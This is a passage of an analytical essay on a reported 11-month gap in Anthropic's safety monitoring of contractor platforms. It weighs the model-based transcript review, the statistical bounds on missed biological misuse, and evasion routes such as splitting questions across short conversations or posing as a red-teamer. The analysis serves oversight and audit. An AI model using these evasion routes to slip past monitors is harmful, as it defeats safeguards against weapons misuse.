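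Anthropic then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the conversations for harmful biological content. The search covered the transcripts the company had retained, according to ai.rud.is. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. That left 440, a figure Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) also reports. All but 62 of the 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

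How much this rules out depends on Sonnet 5's recall, which the press accounts don't report. The table gives the largest number of seriously concerning transcripts there could be with at least a 5% chance that staff would find none. The calculation assumes that Sonnet 5 flags each such transcript with the same probability, independently of the others, and that any it flags would be among the 62 and staff would recognise it.

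| Sonnet 5's recall | Concerning transcripts that could still exist |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

The review is therefore fairly strong evidence against widespread, open misuse, because even a mediocre model should have noticed it many times. It puts no upper bound on the amount of misuse that Sonnet 5 couldn't recognise, or on misuse in transcripts that no longer exist.

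The red-teaming transcripts are another weakness, because red-teamers are supposed to ask for forbidden information and a malicious one would look much like the rest. The Next Web cites a footnote in which Anthropic says a threat actor could probably have got hired by one of its vendors, and notes that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Staff read 30 of these 378 transcripts. Even if all 30 were harmless, the 95% upper confidence bound on real misuse would be 34 of the 378.

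Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Serious help with a biological weapon would probably take weeks of repeated questions. This argument doesn't depend on Sonnet 5's recall, but someone could spread those questions over many short conversations. Searching all of each contractor's transcripts together would test for that.

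The press accounts don't mention any check of transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag. Reading a random 10,000 of them would help only a little. Even if none showed misuse, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 40,000 cases in 133 million if each exchange counted separately. A better check would use the biology red-teaming exercises as test items. If the company knows which conversations came from these exercises, it can use the share that Sonnet 5 flagged to estimate its recall on people who were openly trying to get harmful answers.

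*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers only that section, which does not include the contractor case. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are other similar problems it doesn't know about.

Simple routine checks could have exposed this failure much earlier. A single planted request about biological weapons, sent through the contractor platform in May 2025, would have gone unblocked and left no flag in the log. Comparing flag counts between platforms would also have exposed the failure. The contractor platforms had recorded no flags, but 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 at the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's later system on live traffic.
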